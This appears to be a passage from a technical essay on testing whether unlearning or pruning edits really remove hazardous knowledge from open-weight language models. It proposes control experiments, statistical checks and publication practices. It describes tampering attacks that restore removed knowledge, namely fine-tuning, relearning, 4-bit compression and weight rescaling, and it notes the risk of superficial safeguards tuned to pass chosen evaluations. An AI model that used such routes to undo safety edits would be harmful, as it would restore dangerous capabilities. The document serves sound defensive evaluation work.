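Meta's Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model released in August 2026, is a more recent case. According to its model card, meta-models' *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, it falls outside the definition of "Frontier AI" in Meta's framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark, the model Meta distilled it from. Meta assessed it anyway and rated its risk "moderate or lower" in three areas. For chemistry and biology, the team ran benchmarks, and Muse Glimmer scored lower than Google's Gemma4-31B on tests of molecular biology, human pathogens and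 virology. For cybersecurity and loss of control, Meta inferred the ratings from those of Muse Spark. That inference is reasonable for the model as released, but less so for a version that an attacker has trained for one purpose.

The same page offers the language model only in versions compressed to about 4 bits per weight, so that it fits on consumer hardware. Meta found that compression lowered average accuracy on 15 common benchmarks by 1% or less. This check would be too narrow for an unlearned model, because rounding to 4 bits can bring back unlearned knowledge while barely changing ordinary performance. Developers who publish compressed versions of an unlearned model should also run the tests for hazardous knowledge on those files. The gpt-oss study has a milder form of this problem, because the team tested a near-final version and relied on its similarity to the published one.

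Casper and colleagues say that tampering tests are necessary for judging the real risks of open models, but that the field has no standard procedure for them. They worry that without common tests, developers will have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well on evaluations the developers pick themselves. They want shared benchmarks, and tests that cover pruning, compression, distillation and merging with other models as well as fine-tuning. They also want research into which attack settings are redundant, so that testers with limited compute know which to skip.

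Neither their recommendations nor the gpt-oss study mentions a control edit. The random-change control and the others below are proposals based on research, not existing rules.

### Eight controls

Each control in the table tests a different explanation for a good result. Together they are suited to testing a developer's claim that a safety edit removed knowledge and that fine-tuning cannot easily restore it. The last column lists published uses of these controls, some for other purposes.

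| Control | False conclusion it prevents | Result that would fail the claim | Published use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | A low score after the attack means the edit worked | The unedited model scores about as low | Chen and colleagues |
| Positive control for the attack | The attack failed because the knowledge is gone | The attack also fails here, so the claim is untested | Deeb and Roger |
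| Never-learned reference | Recovery was small, so no knowledge was left | The edited model relearns clearly faster than the reference | Siddiqui and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
| Norm-matched noise | Moving the weights a long way removes knowledge | Noise lowers the hazardous score as much as the edit | Chen and colleagues, one seed |
| Noise plus repair | Targeting the forget set made the edit durable | The untargeted edit is equally durable at the same utility | Siddiqui and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, as unlearning methods |
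| Real update, shuffled | The edit worked because it changed the right weights | The shuffled edit works equally well | Not among Chen and colleagues' controls |
| Same method, unrelated forget set | The edit removed hazardous knowledge in particular | Forgetting something else lowers the hazardous score as much | Not among Chen and colleagues' controls |
| Rescaled copy of the edited model | Slow relearning shows that the knowledge is gone | The copy gives identical answers but relearns quickly | Rosati and colleagues, as an attack |

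Failing one control does not always invalidate the whole claim. If an edit does no better than noise plus repair, that undermines only the claim that careful targeting helped. But if the edited model relearns much faster than a well-matched reference, that casts doubt on the removal claim itself.

### Shuffling the update

A safety edit can be written as an update, ΔW, equal to the edited weights minus the original weights. To make the shuffled control, the tester randomly shuffles the update's entries within the same weight matrix and adds the result to the original model. For example, an update of (0.3, 0, 0, −0.4) might become (0, −0.4, 0.3, 0). Both updates have an L2 length of 0.5 and contain the same values, but they change different weights.

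A shuffled update matches the edit more closely than random noise does. Shuffling RMU's update would change only the few weight matrices that RMU changed, and the changes would be the same sizes, whereas Chen and colleagues' noise changed every MLP weight.

However, a complete shuffle also destroys the structure that training gives to an update. Because each gradient in a linear layer is an output error times an input, the changes in a row or column tend to go together. Take the extreme case, where the whole update to an n-by-n grid is one such product with L2 length d. An input of length 1 pointing in the right direction then changes the output by the full d. After a complete shuffle the changes mostly work against each other, and the largest effect that any input of length 1 can have is roughly

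2d / √n

For a 4,096 × 4,096 grid, that is d/32. Almost any trained update would have a stronger effect than its shuffled copy, even an update unrelated to hazardous knowledge. A stronger effect than the shuffled copy's would therefore be only weak evidence for the developer's claim, though a weaker effect would be strong evidence against it.

A fairer version reorders whole rows and whole columns:

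ΔW_shuffled = P · ΔW · Q

P randomly shuffles the rows and Q does the same for the columns. This keeps the L2 length and all the singular values, so the update can stretch its inputs just as strongly, but it responds to different inputs and changes different outputs. If the real edit lowers the hazardous score much more than the shuffled version does, the edit's location must matter.

Neither shuffle suits a pruning edit. Pruning a weight of 0.3 changes it by −0.3. If a shuffle applies that change to a weight of 0.1, the result is −0.2 instead of zero, so the control no longer prunes anything. The tester should instead prune other weights of similar size in the same rows.

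### Forgetting something else

The unrelated-target control keeps the unlearning method and changes the subject. If a developer used RMU to remove hazardous virology knowledge, the tester starts again from the original model and runs RMU with the same layers, number of steps and settings, but with a forget set about maritime law. The two forget sets should contain similar amounts of text, and the original model should know both subjects about equally well. Because the method is the same, the new update will have much of the structure that a shuffle destroys. If the two edits moved the weights by different distances, the tester can adjust the length of the control run.

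The maritime edit should lower the model's score on maritime law without changing its score on virology. If it lowers the virology score as much as the real edit did, the method is damaging knowledge in general, and the developer cannot present the real edit's effect on virology as targeted removal.

A second control edit that removes a closer subject, such as plant physiology, would test the safety edit's precision. RMU did poorly on precision in Ataee and Triantafillou's sensitivity test. If forgetting plant physiology lowers the hazardous score nearly as much as the real edit does, the method is probably removing biology in general. A developer might accept that loss for safety, but the release report should describe it accurately.

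To compare the real edit with the maritime control, the tester can teach the original model and both edited models the same set of invented facts. A relearning attack with virology text does not allow a direct comparison, because the control edit leaves virology knowledge in place. If both edited models learn the invented facts more slowly than the original, the unlearning method has made the model harder to train, and this may explain part of the real edit's resistance to the virology attack. This check would have been useful for the scrubbed BERT-Tiny model, which relearned more slowly than its reference.

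### How many noise edits to make

A single noise edit can do unusually well or badly by luck. Suppose a tester makes 19 noise edits and ranks them together with the real edit by how far each lowered the hazardous score. If the real edit were no better than noise, it would be equally likely to take any of the 20 places, so it would come first by luck one time in 20, or 5% of the time. In general,

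p = (1 + b) / (1 + N)

where N is the number of noise edits and b is the number that did at least as well as the real one. The value p is the probability of the real edit ranking at least this high if it were no better than noise. With 19 noise edits and none as good, p is 0.05. If two are as good, p is 0.15. With only one noise edit, p can never be lower than 0.5, and reaching 0.01 takes 99.

Chen and colleagues used only one random seed, but their pruning method lowered the hazardous score far more than noise did, so extra draws would be unlikely to reverse the result. Extra draws matter more when the scores are close or when a developer wants to give a probability.

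The calculation assumes that the tester chose the score in advance. If the tester tries five independent scores and reports the best, a useless edit has about a 23% chance of ranking first on at least one of them. The tester also needs to attack every model in the same way. Attacking the real edit with five seeds and keeping the worst result, while attacking each noise model once, would bias the comparison against the edit.

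Ranking first also doesn't show how large the advantage is. The real edit could beat each of the 19 noise edits by a tenth of a point and still leave nearly all the hazardous knowledge in place, so the report needs to include the scores as well as the rank.

Noise of the same L2 length may also do less general damage than the edit, as it did in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Testers can add a second set of noise edits, strong enough to cause the same drop on MMLU as the safety edit. They can use the first set to test whether distance explains the lower hazardous score, and the second to test whether general damage does.

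Nineteen draws are practical for noise and for shuffled updates because making them requires no training. Each unrelated forget set needs a full unlearning run, so a developer may manage only four. The lowest possible p-value is then one in five, so those comparisons have to rely on the size of the difference.

### Running the tests in order of cost

The tests that take the least compute involve no training. The tester scores the original and edited models on hazardous questions, harmless related subjects and general knowledge. The hazardous questions should appear both as bare multiple choice and in the model's normal chat format, since TAR's first release scored low in one format and high in the other. The tester also scores every compressed version the developer plans to publish, and then the noise and shuffled edits. An edit that fails these tests isn't worth attacking, and noise edits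 that leave the model working don't need an attack at this stage.

Next, the tester briefly fine-tunes the edited model, the unedited model and the positive control on harmless text. If the hazardous knowledge returns in the edited model, the removal claim has failed, and the test required no hazardous text. A reference model that never learned the hazardous knowledge would help rule out the possibility that the harmless text taught some of the answers.

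The tester should run a full search over attack settings on any edit that survives. At 14 billion parameters, each run takes over an hour, so trying 40 settings on each of four models (the edited one, the unedited one, the positive control and a reference) would take more than 160 hours for one kind of attack, before any repeats with new seeds. The tester then repeats the most successful attacks on several rescaled copies of the edited model. Making the copies takes almost no time, but each must be attacked separately.

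The controls that use unrelated forget sets or noise plus repair take about as much compute as the original edit, or more if the repair is long. They are worth running only if the edit has passed everything else and the developer claims that it was specific or well targeted. Training a full-size reference model without the hazardous material takes the most compute of any control, so most developers will have to rely on a smaller published pair of models or on invented facts.

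The positive control is the one exception to this order. The tester should prepare it early, even though it takes some training, because a failed attack means little without it.

### Cost, hazardous data and what to publish

Small developers may not be able to afford hundreds of hours of testing for each release, but they can't credibly claim that an attack would be difficult without running at least a few. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The full set of controls takes more work, but only developers who claim removal need it. Those releasing a weak model can argue from its low capability, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and those with a small budget can make a narrower claim, such as that the edit survived 500 steps of fine-tuning on harmless text.

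The objection about hazardous data is more serious, because a realistic attack needs dangerous text and, if it succeeds, produces a dangerous model. But a developer who has used unlearning already holds a forget set and the unedited model, so testing inside the same secure system adds little new hazardous material. Tests that use noise, shuffled updates, compressed versions or fine-tuning on harmless text don't need hazardous data.

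Outside testers can use the public WMDP questions as attack data, but they then need different questions for the final score. They can also use the 1,111 dangerous questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks that Dombrowski and colleagues published. These come without answers, so testers can measure whether a model complies but not whether its answers are correct. Tests with these substitutes will probably underestimate what an attacker with expert data could do. For models near a danger threshold, someone has to run the realistic attack under tight security.

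Publishing a successful attack could also help real attackers. Wallace and colleagues described their training only in outline and kept the fine-tuned weights private. Withholding the weights is sensible, but the lack of detail about the training makes the result hard to check. Qi and colleagues could find the faults in the tests of TAR and RepNoise because the teams had released their models and code.

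Developers should never publish the control models, because a model with mild noise added, or with its knowledge of maritime law removed, still contains nearly all the hazardous knowledge. The random seed for the noise is also sensitive, because anyone with the seed and the noisy model could subtract the noise and recover the original weights almost exactly. Publishing the weight changes made by the safety edit would be just as bad, since subtracting them from the released model gives back the unedited one.

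The scores carry much less risk, so a release report can list the result for every control before and after each attack, along with utility, the number of draws and seeds, the range of settings and the total computation. The hazardous text, the control models and the exact settings of any attack that worked can go to an independent reviewer instead. The reviewer will also need the original model, and has to trust that it is the one the developer edited. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that could prove how someone trained a model, but these take far too much computation for models with billions of parameters. For now, the reviewer would have to inspect the developer's training records.

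The timing of a review also matters, because a developer can't withdraw open weights after a reviewer finds a fault. Casper and colleagues recommend giving access in stages, starting with a small group, so that developers can change their safeguards before the full release. They also note that some major developers don't consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and that some hinder them with legal terms or technical obstacles. A developer who wants outsiders to believe a removal claim could give outside researchers legal protection and access to the edited model before publishing the weights.
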